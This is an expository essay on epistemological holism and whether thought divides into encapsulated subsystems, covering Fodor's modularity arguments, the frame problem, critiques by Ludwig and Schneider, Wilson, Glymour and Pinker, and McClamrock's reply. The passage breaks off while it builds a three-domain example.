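# Epistemological Holism and the Division of Conceptual Thought into Encapsulated Subsystems

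## The question and the ideas it rests on

Epistemological holism is the thesis that any belief can, in principle, be relevant to the justification of any other. Philosophers associate it mainly with W. V. Quine, who pictured a person's beliefs as a web in which each one connects to the rest. Cognitive science studies the mind as a system that processes information. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cognitive scientists assume that human cognitive capacities depend on a system made up of specific components, and one of their main goals is to identify them. This assumption seems hard to reconcile with holism. If any belief can bear on any other, can thinking still be divided among separable parts?

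In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, usually a firm defender of cognitive science, suggested that thought, unlike perception, probably has no separable parts. He thought this might be why psychologists had made almost no progress in understanding it. Ron McClamrock, in *Holism Without Tears* (1989), put the worry in practical terms: "If it doesn't come in parts, how are we going to build it?" He argued that holism about evidence fails to show that thought has no separable parts. He thought the successes and failures of psychological theories would have to settle whether it does.

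### Evidence from anywhere

McClamrock illustrates epistemological holism with an example in which a fact about coffee bears on a decision about voting. Someone discovers that the coffee she is drinking is brand X. She knows that her companion bought it and that the good people are all boycotting brand X. She concludes that he is not one of the good people, and that she had better not let him persuade her to vote Republican.

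The discovery about the coffee bears on her vote only through her other beliefs, about who bought the coffee, who is boycotting the brand and whose advice deserves trust. Without the boycott, the same discovery would not affect her vote. So the thesis allows that most beliefs are irrelevant to most others most of the time, but it rules out a boundary fixed in advance. Nobody can list beforehand the beliefs that will never matter to a given question, because one new belief may connect them to it. McClamrock identifies this with what AI researchers call the frame problem: how to put a frame around the representations that need updating after a new piece of information, or around those worth consulting when a problem comes up.

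Fodor called belief formation of this kind isotropic and Quinean, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) quotes his explanations of both terms. Belief formation is isotropic if evidence for a hypothesis may come from any part of what one knows. Fodor wrote that, in principle, "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only someone could think of a way to connect them. Belief formation is Quinean if the support for a hypothesis depends on properties of the whole belief system, such as simplicity or conservatism (roughly, how few of one's existing beliefs one would have to give up).

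Suppose two hypotheses about a star fit the observations equally well, but one of them would force astronomers to abandon much of settled physics. The other is more conservative, which astronomers can tell only by comparing the hypotheses with the rest of what they believe. Isotropy concerns where relevant evidence may lie, and a single distant fact can illustrate it. The Quinean property concerns the belief system as a whole, so it looks harder to accommodate in a mechanism with limited access to what the person knows. Such a mechanism might receive one fact from botany, but it is less obvious how it could take account of the simplicity of the whole system.

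### Three theses that share a name

Epistemological holism is about justification, or what would count as a reason for what. Processing holism is the thesis that the mechanisms of thought have no parts that work on a restricted body of information. The first does not by itself imply the second, because a fact can be relevant even if no one uses it. If a juror knows something that discredits a witness but doesn't think of it during the trial, the fact still counts against the witness. The two are easy to confuse because it is natural to suppose that a mind that ought to take everything into account must have a mechanism that can survey everything. Fodor and McClamrock disagree about whether there is a good further argument from epistemological holism to processing holism.

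Meaning holism is a thesis about language and concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines it as the view that a change in the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the others. McClamrock illustrates it with the word "polio". If a word's meaning is its place in a person's entire set of beliefs, then the meaning of "polio" changes for her when she learns what causes the disease, and again when she learns that her Aunt Sally had it as a girl.

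Epistemological holism leads to meaning holism only with an extra premise. One such premise is verificationism, the doctrine that the meaning of a sentence consists in the way experience would confirm it. If experience confirms sentences only as a body, and meaning is a matter of confirmation, then meaning also belongs to the body of sentences as a whole. Fodor accepts holism about confirmation but rejects the premise about meaning. He and Ernest Lepore objected that meaning holism makes it impossible to change one's mind, because if every change of belief alters the meaning of every word, the sentence one rejects today no longer expresses what one accepted yesterday. McClamrock does not accept meaning holism either, so he and Fodor do not disagree about it, and the question about separable parts arises whichever theory of meaning is correct.

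### Explaining a system by its parts

The relevant notion of a part comes from functional decomposition, a standard way of explaining complex systems. An investigator divides a system into parts by function, describes what each part does, and shows how the parts together produce the system's behaviour. Physiologists explain circulation this way, describing the heart as a pump and the veins as channels that carry blood back to it.

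McClamrock's example from computing is more useful for understanding the mind. An arithmetic subroutine is a section of a program that does calculations for the other sections. The larger program may call it to multiply 24 by 19 on one occasion and 56 by 82 on another. The reasons for each call may involve much of what the program is doing, but we can ignore them when explaining the subroutine's behaviour. To explain why it returns 456 for the first call, we need to know only its internal structure, the two numbers and the operation requested.

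A message is a representation that passes from one subsystem to another, like the pair of numbers here. The subroutine is directly sensitive to the messages it receives, but only indirectly sensitive to whatever determined which ones it receives, which could be almost anything elsewhere in the program.

The rest of a system can also lack access to information that a subsystem uses. In a bookkeeping program, the addition subroutine may have access to the place in memory where it keeps a running total, while the main routine, which balances the books, does not. The main routine sends problems to the subroutine and gets answers back.

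Parts of this kind don't need their own physical location. A corporation's purchasing department may have staff in several buildings, and subroutines typically have no distinct place in the machine. The parts can also interact with one another, but on Herbert Simon's notion of near-decomposability, these interactions must be weak compared with those inside each part.

### Fodor's modules

*Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) describes a module as, in effect, a special-purpose computer with its own proprietary database. While it works, a module has access only to that database and to what the senses are currently supplying, so it cannot use at least some of the information available to other cognitive processes. This inability to consult information held elsewhere in the mind is called informational encapsulation. Fodor attributes it to the mind's relatively fixed architecture,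 so merely overlooking something does not show that any part of a person's mind is encapsulated.

Fodor arrived at the idea by comparing perception with reflexes. If a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you will blink even though you know he would never hurt you. The blink involves no inference and does not depend on what you believe about your friend. Choosing a chess move, by contrast, requires inference and depends on what you believe and want. Fodor argued that perception requires inference, as chess does, but resembles the blink in not depending on the person's beliefs and desires. It requires inference because the stimulation that reaches the eye does not by itself determine what is out there, so the visual system has to contribute information of its own. Yet this information may come from a limited store. Fodor complained that earlier psychologists, including Jerome Bruner, had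 gone from "perception uses background information" to "perception can use whatever the person knows" without noticing that the second claim does not follow from the first.

Perception might have access to no background information, to some of it, or to everything the person knows. Perception requires inference, and inferences need premises, so it must have access to at least some information. Fodor used a visual illusion to decide between some and all.

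Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, trace the illusion to the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer, who described it in 1889. It consists of two lines of equal length, one with ordinary arrowheads whose fins fold back over the line, and the other with fins that spread outwards. The line with the outspread fins looks longer, even to a viewer who has measured both lines and knows that they are equal. Her belief is directly relevant to judging the lines' lengths, but neither that belief nor a desire for the illusion to go away changes what she sees.

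Fodor concluded from this only that the share of what one knows that affects how one sees is "at most, less than all of it". A single belief that vision cannot use counts against unrestricted access, but it leaves open how much vision can use, and he offered the illusion only as prima facie evidence. He also set three conditions for showing that a perceptual system is not encapsulated. First, the information that influences the system must come from outside its own database. Showing that people perceive spoken words better than nonsense words would not meet this condition, for example, because a language module can be expected to contain a vocabulary. Second, the information must affect perception itself, not a later judgement. Third, the system must be the one that normally does the perceiving, not a backup that takes over when the stimulus is very poor.

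The condition about judgement has proved important. In one experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who threw a heavy ball at a target estimated that it was farther away than people who threw a light one did, which suggested that effort had changed how the distance looked. When experimenters in a follow-up study told participants to go by visual appearance alone, the difference disappeared. Those who threw the heavy ball in the first study had probably judged the target to be farther away because it was harder to hit. Researchers still dispute other reported influences of belief and desire on vision, so the hypothesis that vision is encapsulated is well supported but not established.

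Researchers also disagree about where the illusion comes from. Studies from the 1960s reported that its strength varies greatly between societies and that some people, such as San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, hardly see it. Amir and Firestone reject the conclusion that culture produces the illusion. They point out that it occurs in other species and in touch, and that people born blind experience it once surgeons have restored their sight. The dispute continues, but Fodor's use of the illusion does not depend on the outcome, because his point was that a viewer's present knowledge fails to correct what she sees. Growing up among right-angled buildings might slowly shape her visual system, and her beliefs at any given moment might still not affect how it works.

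### What encapsulation is not

Fodor listed nine features that tend to go together in perceptual systems, and he counted a system as modular if it had most of them to some interesting extent. Encapsulation was the most important. Evidence that a system has one feature doesn't establish that it has the others, even though they often occur together, and several of them are easy to mistake for encapsulation.

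A subsystem is domain specific if it handles only one class of inputs or problems, whatever information it may consult. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes this from encapsulation, which limits the information a mechanism can use once processing has begun. An adviser who answers only questions about chess, but may search an entire library for the answers, is domain specific without being encapsulated. A program that checks whether a conclusion on any subject follows from given premises, using only those premises and the rules of logic, is encapsulated but not domain specific.

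This distinction depends on what counts as an input. If everything a system used in its work were an input, every system would count as encapsulated, and the term would not distinguish between them. The relevant difference is between receiving a belief and being able to search for it. A subsystem that receives one belief from outside but cannot search for others is still encapsulated from those others.

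Philosophers also disagree about how strict the restriction should be. Peter Carruthers distinguishes narrow-scope encapsulation, under which a system can use no outside information while it works, from wide-scope encapsulation, under which it merely cannot use all of it. Fodor's concept is narrow-scope. Carruthers holds that the whole mind, including thought, consists of modules, but he can hold this only because he requires no more than wide-scope encapsulation.

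Inaccessibility restricts the flow of information out of a system, while encapsulation restricts the flow in. A listener who understands a sentence is aware of what the speaker said but not of the intermediate analyses of sound and grammar that produced this understanding. Similarly, the main routine in the bookkeeping program cannot access the running total.

Whether a system is innate depends on how it came to exist. Fodor believed that modules are largely innate, but a programmer can write an encapsulated subroutine, and nothing in the definition prevents a learned skill from being encapsulated. Location in the brain is also a separate question. Fodor expected restrictions on information flow to show up as specialised neural structures, which is a reasonable guess about brains. But a functional component doesn't have to occupy one place, as the example of the scattered purchasing department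 shows.

Fodor contrasted modules, which handle perception and the analysis of language, with central processes, which handle thinking, problem solving and the fixing of beliefs. He described central processes as slow, largely under voluntary control and, above all, unencapsulated, since the higher a process is, the more it depends on combining information from seemingly unrelated subjects. He thus accepted for thought something close to the unrestricted access that the Müller-Lyer illusion had led him to reject for vision.

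## Fodor's argument from scientific reasoning, and what scientists do

Fodor used the Müller-Lyer illusion to argue that vision cannot consult everything a viewer knows, but he had no comparable demonstration that thought can. He admitted that psychologists knew so little about the higher mental processes that they could hardly say which ones there were, so he relied on an analogy with science. He regarded scientific discovery as everyday thinking on a larger scale, and philosophers had at least studied how scientists justify their conclusions.

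### The argument of 1983

Fodor's argument in *The Modularity of Mind* has five steps:

1. Scientific confirmation is isotropic, since evidence may come from any field, and Quinean, since support depends partly on the whole body of theory.
2. Everyday belief formation resembles scientific confirmation in both respects.
3. So everyday belief formation is also isotropic and Quinean.
4. A process with these properties needs access to everything the thinker knows, so central processes are unencapsulated.
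5. Cognitive scientists have made progress only on encapsulated processes, and may be unable to make progress on any others. A science of thought may therefore be out of reach.

The analogy is plausible because scientists and ordinary thinkers both depend on nondemonstrative inference, in which the evidence supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Suppose a doctor knows that every patient on a ward has measles and that Tom is on the ward. It follows that Tom has measles, and nothing she learns later can make this inference invalid. But if she infers it from his fever and rash, almost anything she learns later might weaken the inference. She might find out that he is allergic to strawberries and ate some yesterday, or that the laboratory mixed up its samples. She could not have listed all such facts in advance. Fodor thought that nobody understood this kind of inference, in science or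 in a single mind.

Fodor also gave a reason for expecting a mind to combine encapsulated perception with unencapsulated thought. An animal has to detect nearby things quickly, and it does better to jump away from a harmless stick than to step on a snake. Fast perception is therefore useful even if it makes some mistakes. But many regularities in the world can't be seen in a single glance, so an animal also benefits from slower processes that combine information from the senses with what it already knows.

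The appeal to survival supports the claim that thought uses more information than perception does, but not the claim that it can use everything. Fodor had accused Bruner of confusing the corresponding claims about perception. The claim that thought has unrestricted access still depends on the analogy with science. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, objects that Fodor reached his conclusion about central processes mainly through this analogy, without analysing experimental work on reasoning, problem solving or decision-making.

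The inference from an isotropic and Quinean process to a mechanism with access to everything is also questionable. McClamrock rejects it because messages might carry information from elsewhere to a restricted mechanism.

Fodor was pessimistic about a science of thought because of his account of why the study of perception had succeeded. If a perceptual system uses only a limited store of information, psychologists can investigate it without a theory of the rest of the mind. They cannot study thinking in this way if it might draw on any information in the mind. Wilson reports Fodor's generalisation, jokingly presented as a law, that the more global a psychological process is, the less chance anyone has of understanding it.

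Fodor stated this conclusion cautiously, writing that the lack of progress "may well be" due to the absence of modules. There are other possible explanations. For example, an experimenter can control what appears on a screen much more easily than what comes to a participant's mind, which would make thought harder to study even if it had encapsulated parts. The lack of progress is therefore weak evidence about how thought works, though it would be unsurprising if Fodor were right.

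### The frame problem

Researchers in artificial intelligence had already met a practical version of this difficulty in the frame problem, which originally concerned how to state, in a logical language, what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a household robot carries a lamp from the study to the bedroom. This changes the lamp's location and makes the study darker, but it doesn't affect the lamp's colour or the price of bread. A programmer would have to write far too many rules to cover separately everything that the move leaves unchanged. If the robot instead checked each of its beliefs after every action, it would have little time left to act.

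Logicians have since found compact ways of stating that things stay as they are unless an action affects them. These don't solve the broader version of the problem that McClamrock describes and that concerned Fodor, which is about which beliefs to update or consult. A thinker would be more efficient if she looked only at the relevant beliefs, but it seems she would have to look at all of them to find out which are relevant.

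Many researchers at the time hoped to avoid this problem by storing knowledge in ready-made packages. One kind was a script, an outline of a routine situation such as a restaurant visit, in which a customer sits down, orders, eats and pays. A program with this script can infer that a customer who ordered soup probably ate it. But the script doesn't cover what happens if the customer smells smoke, or recognises the waiter as the man who stole her car. A programmer can add rules for these cases, but cannot foresee everything that might matter in a restaurant.

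Fodor dismissed scripts and similar devices as "jumped-up habits". He thought that by dividing knowledge into specialised packages, researchers had left out what was most characteristic of thinking, especially the use of information from unrelated subjects and the tendency to draw analogies. This criticism applies most clearly to packages whose contents and uses the programmer fixed in advance. Fodor would need a separate argument against a system that could revise its packages or exchange information between them.

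Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and early critic of artificial intelligence, had already doubted, as Fodor did, that the programs of their day could pick out what was relevant from everything a person knows. He argued that people recognise what matters in a situation through skill and familiarity with human practices, and that programmers cannot reduce this familiarity to a list of facts and rules. Dreyfus took this as a reason to reject the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a form of computation. Fodor, a leading defender of that theory, at first concluded only that psychologists had no good theory of thought.

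By 2000 Fodor had come closer to Dreyfus's position. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, he argued that the computational theory he had helped to found could not explain central processes. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, point out that several different problems are called the frame problem. They distinguish the problem of relevance from the one Fodor emphasised in 2000, which concerns properties such as simplicity.

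### The argument of 2000

On the classical computational theory, thinking consists of operations on mental representations that depend on the representations' form, not their meaning. A machine can derive "B" from "A" and "if A then B" by matching the shapes of the symbols, whatever they stand for. Fodor called such formal properties syntactic. In this sense, the syntax of a representation includes which symbols it contains as well as how they are arranged. "Dog" and "tree" are both nouns, as Ludwig and Schneider note, so a system that registered only grammatical category could not tell them apart.

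Fodor thought that syntax in this sense is local. The syntax of a mental representation depends only on its own parts and their arrangement, just as the spelling of a word doesn't depend on the words around it. But some properties that affect our thinking seem to depend on context. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there, even though the representation has the same syntax in both cases. Fodor concluded that the simplicity of a thought cannot be a matter of its syntax, and so that the classical theory cannot explain how simplicity affects what we think.

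Ludwig and Schneider explain why it would defeat the purpose of the theory to reply that a representation's syntax could vary with the plan it belongs to. If one representation could have different syntax in different plans, we could not learn from generalisations about syntax what that representation contributes to thinking. If instead a difference in syntax always made it a different representation, the sailor and the driver would not share the thought that there will be no wind, and psychologists could not explain how the same belief leads people with different plans to do different things. Meaning holism similarly makes it hard to say that two people with different beliefs mean the same thing by a word.

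Ludwig and Schneider set out Fodor's argument in ten steps, which can be shortened as follows:

1. The simplicity of a theory or plan affects thinking, so what a belief contributes to its simplicity also affects thinking.
2. By definition, the simplicity of a belief is whatever determines how much the belief complicates or simplifies any theory we add it to.
3. If the classical theory is true, the simplicity of a belief must be the same in every context.
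4. If it is the same in every context, the belief must add the same amount of complexity to every theory.
5. But the same belief can make a large difference to one theory and almost none to another.
6. So the classical theory is false.

They argue that this argument is self-defeating, because Fodor's own definitions and assumptions show that one of its premises is false. The problem is the move from a constant property to a constant amount. By analogy, the instruction "double the number" is the same each time, but it adds 3 when applied to 3 and 50 when applied to 50.

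The definition of simplicity allows for the same kind of variation. Let *C(T)* be the complexity of a theory *T*. The amount that a belief *b* adds to the theory is then

*D(b, T) = C(T with b added) − C(T)*.

For a given belief, this formula assigns to each theory the amount by which the belief complicates it. That assignment can stay the same whichever theory the belief is added to, even though the amounts differ between theories. The phrase "whatever determines how much the belief complicates any theory" describes something that fixes the whole assignment rather than a single amount. So even if a belief's simplicity is constant, it doesn't follow that the belief complicates every theory equally.

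A mechanism that responds only to the form of sentences could let the thought that there is no wind have a large effect on the sailing plan and none on the driving plan. Suppose the sailing plan includes the sentence "if there is no wind, the boat will not move". A program can match "there is no wind" with the first half of that sentence, derive that the boat will not move, and mark the plan for revision. If the driving plan contains no sentence about wind, the program finds no match and leaves the plan alone. Each of these operations depends only on the form of the sentences.

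Ludwig and Schneider also construct, and reject, a version of the argument that avoids this mistake. They accept that mental representations might have context-dependent properties that affect thinking in a way no classical theory could explain. But they regard this as an empirical question, and they think such properties are very unlikely to exist. Fodor's argument would have settled the matter without further research. If it fails, the classical theory may still be false, but we would have to find that out by investigating how people think.

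Wilson challenges a different part of the argument, the assumption that computation is local. The system that contains a symbol determines whether the symbol's shape affects a computation. The shapes "A" and "if A then B" lead to "B" only in a system with a rule for drawing that inference. Wilson concludes that a representation's computational properties are not intrinsic to it, because they depend on the larger system.

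This is true, but it leaves much of Fodor's problem unsolved. A person's basic rules of inference may stay the same from Monday to Tuesday while her plans change, and the change of plans makes the lack of wind important. Ludwig and Schneider's reply is more direct, because they grant that syntax is as local as Fodor said it was.

In the 2000 book, Fodor often described the computational theory he was attacking as the claim that the mind resembles a Turing machine. Alan Turing invented this imaginary device, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, for a mathematical proof. In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that no one ever proposed it as a model of the mind. When he calls the mind a computer, he means a system whose physical changes mirror relations such as those of logic or probability. Such a system may work on many representations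 at once or use continuously varying quantities.

A device that processes information locally, reading one symbol at a time, can still respond to global properties if it has enough time and memory. For example, it can find the length of a book by going through it and keeping a running count of the words, even though the length is not a property of any single word.

Fodor considered a more liberal computational theory, on which a mechanism can examine a large set of representations together. According to Pinker, Fodor objected that the mechanism would have to take in an implausibly large database at once, perhaps everything the person knows. This objection, which concerns the amount of computation required, is more serious than the argument about syntax, because a process that takes far too long cannot explain how people make everyday decisions.

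### The cost of holistic inference

Fodor's objection about the amount of computation required assumes that a process sensitive to the whole belief system has to examine the whole system each time. Bayesian networks provide a way to test this assumption. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another. Each point stands for a variable, such as whether a storm occurred, and arrows lead to it from the variables it directly depends on.

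Suppose a network contains 30 variables, each with two possible values. A complete probability table would need more than a billion entries, one for each of the 2³⁰ combinations of values. But if each variable depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most eight probabilities per variable, or 240 in all, because it represents only direct dependencies.

One variable can be evidence about another even if the two are not directly connected. A storm may bring down trees, fallen trees may delay trains, and delayed trains may force an office to cancel a meeting. If a clerk learns that the meeting is off, she should become more confident that there was a storm. She can update her beliefs about the trains, then the trees, then the storm, and each calculation involves only neighbouring variables. If she already knows that the trains are late, and the trains are the only link between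 the storm and the meeting, the cancellation gives her no further evidence about the storm.

When there is only one route between any two variables, a program can update the whole network by passing numbers between neighbours. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables, as long as each one depends directly on only a few others. So the claim that any belief can bear on any other doesn't imply that someone must compare every pair of beliefs. The amount of work depends on how densely the beliefs are connected, and in ordinary life most of them may have few direct connections.

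Bayesian networks can also represent one kind of simplicity. A program choosing between two networks can reward each for fitting the data and penalise it for every additional quantity needed to describe it. Under a common scoring method, the score of the whole network is a sum of terms, one for each variable and the variables on which it directly depends. If the program adds an arrow, it needs to recalculate only the term for the variable the arrow points to. This kind of simplicity is a property of the whole network, but the program can keep track of it through local changes. Scientists may, however, mean something else when they call a theory simple.

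These results show that holistic inference does not always require too much computation, but they do not show that humans can do it. In densely connected networks, the time needed for exact calculation may grow exponentially with the number of variables. Programs then have to use approximations, which may be poor. Inference also depends on the network containing the right connections. In McClamrock's example, the brand of coffee bears on a woman's vote only because she knows about a boycott. A network built before anyone had heard of the boycott might contain no path from coffee to politics.

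A program can look for new connections by comparing different networks, but even ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ networks, and in larger problems the program can examine only a small fraction of them. Fodor's worry about the amount of computation therefore still applies to choosing which connections to consider. How serious the problem is depends on how often people find connections between distant subjects. Fodor took science as his model, and the record of science gives some evidence about this.

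### From scientific norms to individual minds

Against Fodor, Wilson argues that simplicity and conservatism may belong to an account of good reasoning even if no one applies them perfectly. Standard theories of rationality often require people to find the best of all available options, but people have limited time and memory and can only approximate that ideal. A norm that refers to the whole belief system therefore doesn't show that anyone has a mechanism that surveys all of it.

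Fodor also claimed that people in fact judge simplicity and are reluctant to give up their beliefs. Wilson accepts that we make judgements of many kinds, but he finds it unclear why these count as global. For example, someone may prefer one route to another because it has fewer turns, and so judge its simplicity without consulting her beliefs about botany. To support Fodor, her judgement would have to depend on something like the simplicity of everything she believes, and her preference for fewer turns is no evidence that it does.

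Fuller and Samuels (2014), in *Scientific Inference and Ordinary Cognition*, make the related criticism that Fodor confused several distinct claims about the holistic nature of scientific inference because he failed to separate different types of theory about it. For example, the statement that botany constrains astronomy could mean several things. It could be a claim about evidence, that a botanical fact could count for or against an astronomical hypothesis. It could be advice that astronomers should read botany, which would usually waste their time. Or it could be a claim that astronomers do consult botany, which most of them probably don't. Only a claim about how individuals think would bear directly on the mechanisms of thought.

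Fuller and Samuels think there are better ways to relate theories of science to psychology than Fodor's analogy. A weaker form of the analogy might also be defensible. A detective, like a scientist, may solve a problem with a fact that seemed irrelevant. This resemblance supports the claim that everyday belief formation is isotropic, at least sometimes, but it gives much less support to the claim that people respond to the simplicity of their whole belief system.

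In 1985, the American philosopher of science Clark Glymour questioned Fodor's description of science. He argued that scientists cite only a narrow range of facts when they argue for a hypothesis, that they learn to encapsulate their fields, and that they use local checks to keep their claims consistent. A chemist who wants to identify a compound, for example, learns which measurements count as evidence and which differences to ignore. She may compare her result with the known properties of similar compounds, but not with the whole of science. If it conflicts with something in another field, she can leave it to a specialist there to notice.

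Checking beliefs a few at a time cannot guarantee that the whole set is consistent. Suppose someone believes that Ann is older than Bob, Bob is older than Carl, and Carl is older than Ann. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but not all three, so checking them only in pairs would miss the contradiction. Science can tolerate some conflict of this kind. Physicists use both general relativity and quantum theory, although they have no accepted way to combine them under extreme conditions such as those inside a black hole. If scientists can work successfully without making all their theories fit together, Fodor cannot assume that successful thinking requires surveying everything the thinker believes.

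But the narrow range of facts scientists cite doesn't show that their thinking is encapsulated. In his commentary on Fodor, the neurologist David Caplan made a similar point about perception. Suppose everything a listener knows could affect how she analyses the grammar of a sentence. Most of it would still make no difference, because very little general knowledge bears on grammatical structure. Her analysis might then appear encapsulated even though nothing in the design of her mind restricted the information available to it. Similarly, a chemist may ignore botany because it is irrelevant to her problem, not because she is unable to use it.

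Training also differs from the relatively fixed restriction that Fodor had in mind, which keeps the lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion looking unequal even to a viewer who has measured them. A chemist can choose to read a botany textbook and change her mind about a compound if she finds something useful in it. Glymour's observations show that scientists often succeed without drawing on everything they know. To find out whether they could draw on the rest if necessary, we have to look at cases in which a distant field mattered.

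The explanation of the dinosaurs' extinction is one example. In the 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez was studying a thin layer of clay near Gubbio in Italy, which marks the time when the dinosaurs and many other species disappeared. He wanted to know how long the layer had taken to form. His father, the physicist Luis Alvarez, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but reaches the surface in a slow, steady fall of dust from space. The more slowly the clay had settled, the more iridium it should contain.

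The nuclear chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel measured about thirty times as much iridium in the clay as in the surrounding rock. This was far more than the steady fall of dust could plausibly explain. In 1980 the four scientists proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres across had struck the Earth and caused the extinctions.

This case supports Fodor's claim that scientific evidence is isotropic. A measurement of iridium, a rare metal, together with facts about dust from space, became important evidence about the death of the dinosaurs. The scientists had not expected this, since they were trying to measure how quickly some clay had settled. It is harder to conclude anything about how any one of them thought, because four people with different training worked on the problem, and a geologist could use the iridium measurement without knowing everything the chemists knew about obtaining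 it.

Pinker objects to Fodor's analogy partly for this reason. Fodor's example of what computers cannot do was abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Pinker argues that Fodor equated this ability with what the scientific community has achieved over thousands of years, which far exceeds the common sense of any one person. Scientists divide their work, write down their results and correct each other's mistakes. If ordinary people cannot do alone what science has done collectively, a computational theory of the individual mind does not have to explain how they could. In that case, the gap Fodor saw between human thought and computation might not exist.

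Pinker's argument weakens the analogy in both directions. A community of scientists could combine information from many fields even if each member used only a little of it, so the community's ability to connect distant fields doesn't show that each scientist has unrestricted access to what she knows. Specialisation among scientists doesn't show that their minds consist of specialised mechanisms either, because a community could divide its work between narrow fields even if every member were able to think about anything.

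Published papers are therefore limited evidence about how a single mind works. Counting their references could show how often scientists in one field cite work in another, and whether papers that do so have more influence. But a reference list records what the authors chose to acknowledge. It omits most of what they considered and rejected, and it may include work that only one of several authors had read. A scientist who searched an entire library and found three useful books could produce the same list as one who looked at only those three.

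## McClamrock's argument that limited information flow is enough

In his reply to Fodor, McClamrock grants epistemological holism and claims only that it is compatible with functional decomposition, not that thought in fact has separable parts. His reply does not depend on how scientists actually search for evidence. To show that the two are compatible, he needs one believable example of a mechanism that any belief can affect but that works on very little information. He thinks vision may be one.

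### An extra input to vision

McClamrock starts with a black-and-white picture in which most people can't make out anything much. Once told that it shows a Dalmatian sniffing the ground, they usually see the dog. They can then report details that nobody mentioned, such as which paw is farthest forward, so they are not just agreeing that a dog is there. Psychologists now study this effect with similar two-tone pictures called Mooney images. *MooneyMaker* (2026) explains that these are hard to recognise because a viewer cannot easily tell whether an edge belongs to an object or to a shadow.

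Something similar happens in hearing. When Mick Jagger sings a phrase that could be "he prayed" or "depraved", a listener who checks the lyric sheet then hears the words clearly.

These cases seem to conflict with the Müller-Lyer illusion. Measuring the two lines does not change how long they look, but telling a viewer about the dog changes how the picture looks. If vision can use what a viewer has just learned about the picture, it does not seem to be encapsulated.

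McClamrock suggests that the sentence about the dog may work like priming, in which one stimulus affects how easily a person recognises the next. He cites experiments by David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt in which people recognised "doctor" as a word more quickly if they had just seen "nurse". Seeing "butter" sped up recognition of "bread" in the same way, but seeing "nurse" did not. Priming effects fade quickly, and they interfere with one another. Someone primed for both red and green responds to either colour more slowly than someone primed for that colour alone.

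In these experiments the prime comes from outside the viewer, but McClamrock conjectures that people can also prime their own vision. A viewer who hears about the Dalmatian would form an image of a dog and pass it to her visual system, which would test it against the picture as a hypothesis.

McClamrock finds some support for this in an experiment that Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard published in 1973. As he describes it, participants saw a symbol, such as a letter, and then decided whether a second symbol was the same or a mirror image. They took longer if the second symbol was tilted, but the delay disappeared if they knew the angle in advance and had time to rotate their image of the first symbol. So information from outside vision helped them once they had used it to alter an image. The evidence is only suggestive, because comparing two symbols is a different task from finding a dog in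 an unclear picture.

If the conjecture is right, vision has two inputs, stimulation from the eyes and the prime, and it interprets them using its own rules and stored information. It has no access to the viewer's other beliefs about dogs or to her reasons for expecting to see one. But any of her beliefs might affect which prime she supplies. McClamrock imagines walking at night along a path that he has good reason to think is full of dangerous animals. He would probably prime his vision with images of things lurking in the shadows. His reasons might come from a newspaper, a footprint or a friend's joke, but his visual system would receive only the images.

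Primes fade and interfere with one another, so they can supply only a little information at a time. This limit matters to the argument because if a viewer could prime her visual system with all her beliefs at once, it would make little sense to call the system encapsulated.

### Direct and indirect sensitivity

On this account, vision is directly sensitive to the shape of the image it receives and only indirectly to the beliefs that led the viewer to form that image. The image may represent her dog Fido, whom she has owned for six years and who is afraid of thunder, to the rest of her mind, but it represents only something with a certain shape to her visual system.

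McClamrock explains the difference with a distinction from the philosopher Robert Cummins. An operation's descriptive properties are those it has locally, whatever system it belongs to. Its interpretive properties depend on its role in the larger system. For example, a computer's processor may copy the contents of a certain place in memory into a register, a small store inside the processor. That is a descriptive account. An interpretive account would say that this same operation fetches the next digit in a calculation in one program, or the next letter in a line of text in another.

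Whether a property counts as descriptive depends on the level at which we analyse the system. Suppose a program takes the first item on a list, and this happens to be the name of the student with the highest mark. Relative to the program, "take the first item" is a descriptive account and "find the best student" is an interpretive one. But relative to the processor, "take the first item" is an interpretation of a series of smaller operations. The descriptive properties of a message between two conceptual domains therefore need not be as simple as a visual shape.

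The distinction does not by itself show that a system has parts. On the classical computational theory, every mental process responds only to the form of representations, but a single process could do this and still search everything a person believes. A subsystem is isolated because only some representations can reach it. McClamrock likewise attributes the isolation to limited information flow, and he treats a change of format, such as from sentence-like to image-like representations, as just one place where such a limit may occur.

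The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three ways to resist Fodor's argument that central processes are not modular. One could deny that central processes are global, that global processes must be unencapsulated, or that modules must be encapsulated. It describes the second as the least attractive, because global processes seem unencapsulated almost by definition.

McClamrock's main argument is nevertheless closest to the second. A single process that consults everything a person knows is not encapsulated. But several encapsulated processes that exchange messages may together form a global system, one that any belief can affect, even though each process can consult only a small part of what the person knows. Fodor needed to show that the individual processes could not be encapsulated either.

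### From vision to concepts

McClamrock proposes that thought might be organised in the same way. He compares conceptual domains to isolated virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer that exists only as software, and several can run on one physical computer without access to one another's contents. Each domain would have a complicated internal structure of inferences and associations but would accept only certain inputs from outside. Domains would pass data to one another, but not the interpretive roles of the data, so a representation's role in one domain would not affect how another processed it.

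He does not work through an example, but we can construct one from the woman whose companion bought brand X. Suppose her beliefs belong to three domains, concerned with shopping, people and politics:

1. The shopping domain contains the information that the coffee is brand X and that her companion bought it, along with the brand's price and taste. It sends the people domain the message "he bought brand X".
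2. The people domain contains the belief that the good people are all boycotting brand X. It derives the conclusion that he is not one of them, and sends the politics domain the message "do not rely on him".
3. The politics domain had been giving some weight to his arguments for voting Republican. It now gives them less.

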